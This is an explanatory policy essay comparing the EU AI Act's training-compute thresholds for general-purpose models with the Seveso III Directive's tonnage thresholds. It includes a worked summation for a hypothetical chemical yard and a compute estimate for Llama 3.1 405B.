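# Training-compute thresholds for AI models compared with the Seveso thresholds for stored chemicals

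## Why regulators sort by quantity

The Seveso III Directive is the European Union's law on preventing major accidents at sites that hold dangerous substances, such as refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Both laws reserve their strictest duties for the sites or models that could do the most damage. They identify these mainly by a quantity, which is the tonnage of dangerous substances at a site or the amount of computation used to train a model.

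Regulators use tonnes and computation as proxies for the capacity to cause large-scale harm, which is hard to measure directly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law for members of parliament, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and computation is the usual rough measure of those. Tonnage has a fairly intuitive link to harm, since a bigger tank can release a bigger cloud. It is much less clear whether computation is as good a proxy.

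Regulators accept proxies because close study takes time and they have many sites and models to cover. Seveso applies to some 11,000 sites across the Union, according to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026). The European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced AI models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the Act's main training-compute threshold by the end of 2028. If the unit stayed the same size, it would have roughly three to nine of these models per staff member, in addition to any models below the threshold.

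Evaluating an AI model's actual risks is expensive, and someone has to decide which models to evaluate before their risks are known. This complicates a reasonable objection that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised in 2024, the year he vetoed a state bill containing a computation threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

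### From Seveso to Seveso III

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan. Magenta attributes the accident partly to faster production and poorly managed procedures. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of weedkillers and fungicides, and the cloud that escaped contained TCDD, an extremely toxic and persistent dioxin for which the law now sets a separate, very low limit. The cloud contaminated large parts of the district and exposed thousands of people, and the clean-up was long. The municipality of Seveso was the worst affected.

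The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive, 82/501/EEC, in 1982 and replaced it in 1996 with Directive 96/82/EC, or Seveso II. According to IEEP (2022), an environmental policy institute, Seveso II required dangerous sites to have safety reports and emergency plans. In 2012 the European Union adopted the version now in force, Directive 2012/18/EU, or Seveso III. Its preamble lists the later disasters at Bhopal, Schweizerhalle, Enschede, Toulouse and Buncefield alongside Seveso itself.

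### Counting computation

Training compute is a less familiar measure than tonnes. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means running a great deal of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting those numbers, which takes arithmetic. A single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed.

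The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten. So 10^25 is a hundred times as large as 10^23, though it's easy to misread as only slightly larger.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10^23 operations would keep about ten of these chips busy for a year, and a run of 10^25 about a thousand. Real training runs need more chips, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. Heim and Koessler also estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, assuming a fairly low rental price and excluding staff. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so a 10^23 run would cost about $70,000, which a university department could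 afford.

European law uses both figures. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, 10^23 helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and that the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The presumption holds unless the party concerned shows otherwise.

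### What it means to cross the line

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and who is exposed to it. A full tank of chlorine is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk beside the school is far greater. Similarly, an AI model's ability to find vulnerabilities in software is a hazard, and the risk depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many malicious people are able and willing to use the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society's institutions cope when things fail.

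Tonnage and training compute are at best measures of hazard, because they leave out the state of a chemical site's valves and its distance from the nearest houses, or a model's safeguards and who has access to it. It would therefore be unfair to criticize either measure for failing to predict accidents.

Compute, though, is less directly tied to harm than the quantity of a chemical such as chlorine, which can itself escape and poison people. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss (smaller errors on the data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each link had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung,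 2024) likewise calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but recommends it because it is relatively easy to measure.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them to trigger scrutiny, not to determine that a model is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter. Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the resulting duties should be. Tests of what a model can do should then determine whether more burdensome duties apply.

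Both laws require more than scrutiny. Operators of Seveso sites must take measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, but must also reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler concede that these last duties may seem to go beyond what a crude number can justify. They respond that codes of practice can vary the duties according to what evaluations find, and that a provider may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. If that is right, the label mostly means that nobody yet knows enough to rule out the harm, which is a decent reason to examine a model more closely but not to call it dangerous.

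Any threshold will catch some harmless cases, whose owners then pay for assessments that find nothing, and miss some dangerous ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that models above the line may pose no more risk than models below it, and that near-term risks may go unnoticed. Cohere is an AI developer and has an obvious interest in the matter. Its critique also argued that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but this is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the European threshold within months.

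Lowering a threshold catches more of the risky cases but also more of the harmless ones. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for AI models as it stood in 2024. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only models beyond the most advanced then available, so it would have burdened very few firms but might have missed a risky model already in use. A threshold of 10^24 would have left a wide margin of safety but included models that later turned out to be harmless. Only a better proxy would reduce both kinds of error. An unnecessary safety report wastes money, whereas an accident at an uninspected warehouse can kill people. That favours a lower threshold, provided the regulator has enough staff to handle the extra cases.

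### Four tests for a threshold

Writers on AI regulation have borrowed from many other fields. Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with two existing ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether contaminants have passed a certain concentration before it begins a thorough ecological assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms at 45 million monthly users. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that other researchers draw on nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. The closest comparison with chemicals regulation is a blog post by ldodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which suggested as a thought experiment that developers might register and test AI systems much as firms register chemicals under REACH, the EU law on substances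 that firms make or import in large amounts. The post covers registration and shared testing data but not compute.

No published work appears to compare compute thresholds with Seveso's, and no evidence shows that the AI Act's drafters copied the directive. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, models such as ChatGPT arrived while the Act was going through the legislative process, and lawmakers added separate rules for them with compute as the dividing line.

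Heim and Koessler list six properties that make compute useful to a regulator. Compute tracks risk, it is easy to measure and hard to circumvent, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with a developer's budget. Condensing these properties and adding the ability to fix mistakes gives four tests that apply to tonnes of chemicals as well as FLOP.

Quantity thresholds differ in how well they track possible harm. For chemicals, the Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* states the ideal as "Equivalence of Harm": the threshold quantity in each category should be enough to cause the same degree of harm. A very poisonous gas therefore has a lower threshold than a fuel. The 10^25 threshold for training compute has no such adjustment and is the same for every general-purpose model.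 In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still judge compute the best proxy available before a model's release, but they find that its correlation with capability has weakened, partly because newer systems gain from extra computation when answering questions.

The quantity also has to be measurable, preferably before any harm occurs and without relying on the owner's word. An inspector can compare a stock record with the tanks on site. A developer can calculate compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and a cloud company can check the chips and hours without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler graded eleven possible measures, and compute scored "high" for ease of measurement but only "medium" for correlation with risk. Direct estimates of risk scored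 high on correlation but low on ease of measurement, which is the main reason to use a proxy.

A good threshold is also hard to avoid without reducing the danger. An operator who halves a stock of fuel to escape stricter duties has also halved the amount that can burn. Heim and Koessler think compute does well by this test, because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a less capable model. Cohere, by contrast, expects developers to game the threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument depends on the methods staying the same, and better algorithms deliver the same capability with less compute. They count that as gradual progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but the model that falls below the threshold is just as capable whichever it is called.

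Last, someone must be able to correct the threshold when it is wrong, either in a single case or for everyone. The AI Act provides for both. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is hard. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models just above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. Cheaper hardware is another reason to raise it, because it brings smaller firms over the threshold and adds to their regulatory burden. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

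## A chemical storage site counted under the Seveso III Directive

Suppose a chemicals distributor keeps three dangerous substances in one yard: 6 tonnes of chlorine, 25 tonnes of a toxic liquid and 15 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). None of them reaches the tonnage at which Seveso duties begin for that substance. Seveso still applies to the yard, because the operator must also calculate each stock as a share of its limit and add the shares together. The count takes several steps, and an honest operator could make a mistake in most of them.

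### The site and its largest stock

*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines an establishment as the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including private railway sidings and docks. Moving chlorine to another building in the yard therefore does not reduce the distributor's total. The total excludes a neighbouring firm's stock, but the authorities must identify Seveso sites so close together that an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or worse.

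The directive does not cover some places and activities, such as military sites, most mines, and transport together with the temporary storage directly related to it. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) considers a warehouse operator who stores 20 tonnes of the most acutely toxic class of substances and claims that 16 of them are only in transit. The limits for this class are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 for the upper. Counting only the other 4 tonnes would leave the warehouse outside Seveso, while counting all 20 puts it in the upper tier. The group concluded that all 20 count, because the warehouse exists to store such goods and always has that much on site. The group's answers come out of discussions with Commission staff but are not an official Commission position, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the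 directive means.

The operator counts the largest amount of each substance present, or likely to be present, at any one time. If the distributor usually holds 10 tonnes of the toxic liquid but sometimes takes a 15-tonne delivery before selling any of it, the figure is 25 tonnes, even if the peak lasts only a week. The Seveso Expert Group found no exemption for short periods above the limit, and suggested that operators who temporarily fall below it may prefer to keep complying so that they don't have to resubmit all their documents later.

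The count depends partly on prediction. An operator must also include substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, as dioxin did at the ICMESA plant in 1976. The operator must also notify the authority a reasonable time before any change in stock that would bring the site under Seveso.

### Category limits and named substances

Annex I of the directive lists the limits in two parts. Part 1 sorts substances into categories of health (H), physical (P), environmental (E) and other (O) hazards. Each category has one qualifying quantity for the lower tier and another for the upper tier. These limits are 5 and 20 tonnes for category H1, which covers the most acutely toxic substances, and 50 and 200 tonnes for H2, which covers somewhat less toxic ones. For flammable liquids kept in ordinary conditions, the limits are 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes, so the lower-tier limit is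 a thousand times that of H1.

The categories come from CLP, the EU regulation on classification, labelling and packaging. Some substances have a classification that applies throughout the EU. For the rest, the operator relies on the manufacturer's or importer's own classification, usually given on the product's safety data sheet. A tank's limit can therefore depend on a supplier's judgement, and a reclassification can bring a site under Seveso without any change in what it stores.

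Part 2 lists 48 entries for named substances or groups of substances. Where a substance has its own entry, the quantities there replace those of its category, and they can be lower or higher. Chlorine would have limits of 50 and 200 tonnes as an ordinary H2 substance, but its own entry sets them at 10 and 25. Flammable gases in general have limits of 10 and 50 tonnes, while the entry for liquefied ones, including LPG, sets them at 50 and 200.

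The limits for petroleum products are much more generous. Many of these products would otherwise fall into a category for substances that pollute water, with limits of 200 and 500 tonnes, but their named entry allows 2,500 and 25,000. According to the Seveso Expert Group, this is because the technology and safety systems for petrol are highly standardised and the legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out of Seveso. Standardised safety systems lower the risk by making an accident less likely, and exempting small petrol stations saves paperwork, but neither changes how much damage a given tonnage of petrol could do. Seveso's tonnages are mainly meant to weight substances by hazard, but they also reflect risk and administrative burden.

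Some entries are more closely tailored to their substances. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, depending on its grade, with lower-tier limits from 10 to 5,000 tonnes. Seventeen carcinogens share one entry, and an operator adds their tonnages together. If any of seven named substances also belongs to one of the more dangerous categories of flammable liquid, the stricter of its own limit and the category's limit applies. The Commission can also propose new legislation to exclude a substance that could not in practice cause a major accident.

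In the imaginary yard, all three substances are below their lower-tier limits. The operator holds 6 tonnes of chlorine against a limit of 10, 25 tonnes of the toxic liquid against the H2 limit of 50, and 15 tonnes of LPG against its named limit of 50.

### Adding the shares

Without a further rule, an operator could store just under the limit of ten different poisons and owe nothing. The summation rule closes this gap. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its qualifying quantity (Q) and adds up the results. Seveso applies if

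q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit, once using the lower-tier limits and once using the upper-tier ones. A share of 0.6 means that the site holds 60% of the limit for that substance. This puts very different substances on one scale, so 1 tonne of chlorine counts as much as 5 tonnes of an ordinary H2 liquid.

The European Parliament and Council require separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the relevant requirements apply if any one sum reaches 1. They give no reason in the annex, but a plausible one is that adding shares only makes sense when they represent roughly the same kind of accident. Half the limit of one toxic gas and half the limit of another could together produce a cloud about as dangerous as the full limit of either, but half the limit of a toxic gas and half the limit of something that kills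 fish do not amount to a full-sized accident of any kind.

A substance with several hazards counts in the sum for each of them, so the operator has to check all its classifications first. ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, which records what firms have submitted to the European Chemicals Agency, lists chlorine as toxic if inhaled, very toxic to aquatic life, and an oxidising gas, meaning one that can make other materials burn more fiercely. A second list from the agency, ECHA's *Medical Devices Regulation*, gives chlorine's official EU classification, which also includes the oxidising and toxic classes. Chlorine therefore belongs in all three sums. The toxic liquid has no other classification, so it counts only as a health hazard, and LPG counts only as a physical hazard.

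| Substance | Health | Physical | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, 6 t | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Toxic liquid, 25 t | 25/50 = 0.5 | – | – |
| LPG, 15 t | – | 15/50 = 0.3 | – |
| **Lower-tier sum** | **1.1** | **0.9** | **0.6** |
| **Upper-tier sum** | **0.365** | **0.315** | **0.24** |

The lower-tier health sum is above 1, so the yard is a lower-tier establishment. With the upper-tier quantities, the health sum is 6/25 + 25/200, or 0.365, well below the upper-tier threshold of 1. With the same amount of toxic liquid, the yard would reach the upper tier at about 22 tonnes of chlorine.

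An operator who overlooked chlorine's oxidising class would get a physical sum of 0.3 instead of 0.9. The mistake would be harmless here because the health sum already determines the site's status, but it could change the status of a yard with less of the toxic liquid and a little more LPG. It would also be easy to make. In its own chlorine example, the Seveso Expert Group listed only the toxic and aquatic classes, though it added that a similar calculation might be necessary for physical hazards.

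The same example shows that a named substance keeps its own limit in every sum. Chlorine's 10-tonne limit applies even in the environmental sum, where an unnamed substance equally toxic to aquatic life would have a limit of 100 tonnes. A tonne of chlorine therefore counts ten times as much towards that sum as a tonne of the unnamed substance. The low limit presumably reflects the harm chlorine does to people's lungs, so the environmental figure of 0.6 probably overstates the threat to the local river.

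Substances not named in Part 2 are counted more carefully, with a threshold for each type of hazard. White phosphorus, for example, has no entry in Part 2. It catches fire on contact with air, is toxic and harms aquatic life. An operator with 40 tonnes would divide by 50 for the health and physical sums, giving 0.8 in each, and by 100 for the environmental sum, giving 0.4.

Using separate sums exempts some sites that a single sum would cover. If the yard held only 15 tonnes of the toxic liquid, the health sum would fall to 0.9. The physical sum would stay at 0.9, so Seveso would no longer apply, although a single sum for everything on the site would come to 1.2. Whether the site should be exempt is debatable. If the LPG caught fire, the heat could burst the chlorine tank and cause a toxic release, yet the LPG adds nothing to the health sum, however close the tanks are. On the other hand,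 the rule may overstate the danger from two toxic tanks at opposite ends of a large site, which are unlikely to fail together. A formula that covered every possible chain of events would require much of the analysis that the threshold is supposed to trigger.

The three sums also leave out section O, which covers substances that react violently with water or give off flammable or toxic gas when wet. These count only against their own limits, unless they have another classification. A site could hold 99 tonnes each of two such substances with 100-tonne limits and stay outside Seveso.

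A single substance can have more than one limit, depending on how the operator keeps it. The Seveso Expert Group gives the example of a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable liquid, in ordinary storage, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above its boiling point. The upper-tier limits for these conditions are 50,000, 200 and 50 tonnes. The site holds 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 of these limits, which add up to 0.25, well short of the total of 1 that would put it in the upper tier. The 5 tonnes above boiling point count as much as the 5,000 tonnes in ordinary storage. If the experts had applied the strictest limit to all the o-xylene, the site would have been about a hundred times over it.

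To leave the scope of Seveso, the distributor would have to keep its stock of the toxic liquid below 20 tonnes at all times. The health sum is exactly 1 at 20 tonnes, which is enough to bring the site under the Directive, but 0.998 at 19.9 tonnes. The difference in danger between those two amounts is negligible, as it is between amounts just above and just below any threshold.

### Quantities small enough to ignore

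Sites often have small amounts of many substances, such as gas cylinders in a workshop. Under the 2% rule, the operator can leave out a quantity that is no more than 2% of the relevant limit. For the lower tier, that is 200 kilograms of chlorine or 1 tonne of LPG.

The 2% rule applies only if the small quantity is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. A few chlorine cylinders in an isolated shed can usually be left out of the count. Half a tonne of bottled LPG beside the main chlorine tank must be included, although it is only 1% of the limit, because a fire there might rupture the tank. The 2% rule therefore depends on the layout of the site, unlike the summation rule.

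According to the Seveso Expert Group, an isolated small store can be left out of the sums even when the operator keeps much more of the same substance elsewhere on the site. Where a substance has several hazards, the operator applies the test separately to each. For example, 1.5 tonnes of white phosphorus is 3% of the health and physical limits but only 1.5% of the environmental limit, so an isolated stock of that size would count towards the health and physical sums but not the environmental one.

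In principle these omissions could add up. Fifty substances, each safely isolated and at 2% of its limit, would together equal a full limit, and the operator could ignore all of them. That seems tolerable, since none of the stores could start an accident elsewhere. The rule also affects only whether Seveso applies. Once a site is in the upper tier, the operator has to include the small quantities in the safety report too and explain why they pose no major-accident hazard.

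### Duties in each tier

Seveso operators in both tiers must be able to prove to the authority at any time that they have taken all necessary safety measures. The tiers differ mainly in how much operators must demonstrate in advance and how often inspectors visit.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of substances, quantities, activities and surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Written major-accident prevention policy | Yes, with a review at least every five years | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
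| Safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Internal and external emergency plans | No | Yes, with a test at least every three years |
| Information for the public | Permanently available | Permanently available, and also sent to people likely to be affected |
| Longest normal gap between site visits | Three years | One year |

The prevention policy sets out the operator's aims, the responsibilities of its managers and its commitment to improvement. In the safety report, the operator must identify possible major accidents, show that it has taken the measures necessary to prevent them, and show that the plant's design, construction and maintenance are safe enough. The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions. It must prohibit the use of any site, in either the upper or lower tier, whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

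The operator writes an internal emergency plan for the site, and the public authorities write an external one for the surrounding area within two years of receiving the information they need. The authorities can skip the external plan if the safety report justifies it, for example by showing that no accident could have effects beyond the site. Inspectors can also depart from the usual intervals between visits if their programme is based on a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards.

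The distributor's yard is in the lower tier, so it needs a notification and a prevention policy, and an inspector will normally visit at least once every three years. The directive does not require a safety report or a formal emergency plan for its 6 tonnes of chlorine. How strict this is depends on how dangerous one considers that amount, but the requirements do increase with quantity, in two steps.

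These duties apply to operators through national law, which is sometimes defective. In 2025 the Commission had six proceedings open against member states for failing to transpose the directive correctly. It has since decided to take Poland to the Court of Justice, according to *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), a notice from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain.

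### The 2025 implementation report

Member states report to the European Commission every four years on how they apply the directive. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022. In 2022, Seveso applied to 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states, a third of them in Germany. About 43% of all establishments, or roughly 4,750, were in the upper tier. The Commission reports that the total number of establishments has risen by 168 since 2018, although its totals imply a rise of 223.

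Authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and relied on systematic appraisals for the others. They inspected 86% of lower-tier sites at least once every three years, up from 65%. Nearly all the upper-tier sites that needed an external emergency plan had one. But in 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of these plans in the previous three years, which they blamed mostly on the pandemic. Nine member states shut down all or part of 67 establishments for serious safety deficiencies.

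The EU's accident database lists 62 major accidents over the four-year period, which is between 15 and 16 a year, or about one for every 700 sites. The European Commission concludes that there were 22 a year, and its *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a news item about the findings, gives "under 22". That fits the database's total of 87 events divided by four years, but the total also includes 24 near misses or similar events that member states thought worth learning from, and one event that fell into neither group.

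The true number may be higher. In a footnote, the Commission warns that the database leaves out accidents that are still under investigation or whose reports are not yet final, and that member states take between six months and two years on average to report an incident. The casualty figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 40 deaths over the four years, but the yearly figures in the chart add up to 24, with no explanation.

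The Commission treats its data as evidence that the directive significantly contributes to keeping major accidents rare. That may well be true, but figures for Seveso sites alone can't establish it because there is nothing to compare them with. The figures are even less useful for judging whether the thresholds are in the right place, because the directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers. If a warehouse with a health sum of 0.98 released a toxic cloud and killed ten people, the accident would not meet the definition. The count therefore excludes accidents at sites below the thresholds, which are the best evidence that the thresholds are too high.

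Most of the accidents in the database happened at upper-tier sites, which are a minority of all Seveso sites. This may be good evidence that tonnage tracks hazard, but the thresholds also help determine which accidents get reported. One reporting criterion is that an accident involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, and member states gave the quantity involved as their reason more often than any other. For chlorine, 5% is 1.25 tonnes. A site with 100 tonnes reaches that by losing little more than 1% of its stock, whereas the imaginary yard would have to lose about a fifth. Larger sites would therefore appear more often in the database even if every tonne of chlorine were equally likely to escape from every site. If legislators doubled chlorine's upper-tier threshold, a harmless 2-tonne leak would no longer qualify on quantity alone.

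A better test would compare accident rates at sites just above and just below the threshold, ideally among firms doing similar work. The duties change abruptly there while the stocks barely differ, so a gap in accident rates would suggest how much the duties reduce accidents. The rate below the threshold would show how much danger remains at the sites it excludes. But an operator whose largest sum is 0.95 doesn't have to notify anyone under the directive, so the authorities may not know that the site exists or how often it has accidents.

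## Llama 3.1 405B counted under the EU AI Act

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. Meta also published the model's size, the amount of text it learned from and the number of chips used to train it. Few developers disclose that much. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate the model's training compute and work out which duties the AI Act attaches to it.

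### Counting from the model and its data

The usual rule of thumb needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error and how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much arithmetic.

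Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta gives its training data as about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some arithmetic, mainly where the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. The amount omitted grows with the length of the passage. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues include this arithmetic and get 4.06 × 10^25 operations, only 6 or 7% more than the formula gives. The difference is small because about 95% of the training used passages of around 8,000 tokens. A developer who trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would need the fuller calculation.

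A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the formula should count only the active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. A hypothetical model with the same total size and training data, but only 40 billion active parameters, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

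A developer can do this calculation before training starts, because it must choose the model's size and the amount of data by then. The Act relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25, which can be before the main training run begins.

### Counting from the chips

The alternative is to start with the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

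Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Breakdowns lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1% while Meta was training Llama 3, even though a chip failed about every three hours.

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 68 days. That duration is plausible, since training runs of this kind usually last two to four months.

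If a regulator instead knew the number of chips and the 68-day training time but not the utilisation, the estimate would range from 1.9 × 10^25 at 20% to 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%. That whole range is above 10^25, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the legal status of Llama 3.1 405B, though it could easily matter for a model a third of the size.

The number format is another possible source of error. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits, so assuming 8-bit numbers for a 16-bit training run would double the estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally toward the total, whatever its precision. This seems sensible, because a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

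According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods give similar results when all the figures are available, and differ by at most a factor of two when researchers have to guess some of them. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about how the developer built the model. Its main weakness is that it cannot separate one use of the chips from another. If only some operations count under the law, a developer needs either a breakdown of each training phase or separate chips for those operations.

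A factor of two is tolerable for a quantity that varies by many powers of ten, but it's too much for a model close to the threshold. The European Commission lets providers use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, that allows a range of 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted margin. A chemicals operator whose estimate was that close to a Seveso threshold could check it by measuring the tank again.

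### What belongs in the total

Under the Act's preamble, cumulative compute includes computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model). The main run usually accounts for most of the total, but the rule of thumb is based only on the text a model learns from and leaves out the computation used to produce that text.

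The guidelines give the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. The count excludes experiments that only inform the developer's staff, safety tests, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. The last exclusion complicates the hardware method, because a repeated calculation keeps a chip as busy as a new one.

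Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out of the total. Developers can reuse it in any number of training runs, and an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or which model. The Commission compromised by counting only synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. On that wording, a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing the data, without changing what the model learns from it.

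### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act itself. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

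The Commission derived this figure from a statement in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of about that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission changed the value used in an earlier draft after deciding that some of its original examples, which universities and non-profit groups had built for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

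The eight examples show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the threshold, although the model has fewer than the billion parameters mentioned in the preamble.

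A narrow model can fall outside the general-purpose category however much compute was used to train it. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It exceeds the 10^23 threshold and generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold is also general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The 10^23 threshold therefore resembles a Seveso hazard category, which also combines a quantity with a description of the substance.

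The upper threshold is part of the law. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 380 times the lower threshold and 3.8 times the upper one.

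The AI Act's two thresholds are therefore 100 times apart. For the chemicals in the previous section, the upper-tier quantity is between 2.5 and 10 times the lower. With the AI Act's spacing, chlorine's upper tier would start at 1,000 tonnes instead of 25. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 10^23 FLOP threshold is meant to identify general-purpose models, not a first level of danger. Still, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which might cost over $6 million to train, normally has the same duties as one that a university department could afford.

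### Duties at each line

The duties below come from the Act's Articles 53 and 55. The Seveso tiers are there for comparison.

| | Lower AI line or Seveso tier | Upper AI line or Seveso tier |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | The same duties, plus model evaluation, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
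| **Seveso** | Notification; all necessary safety measures; major-accident prevention policy | The same duties, plus a safety report and emergency plans |

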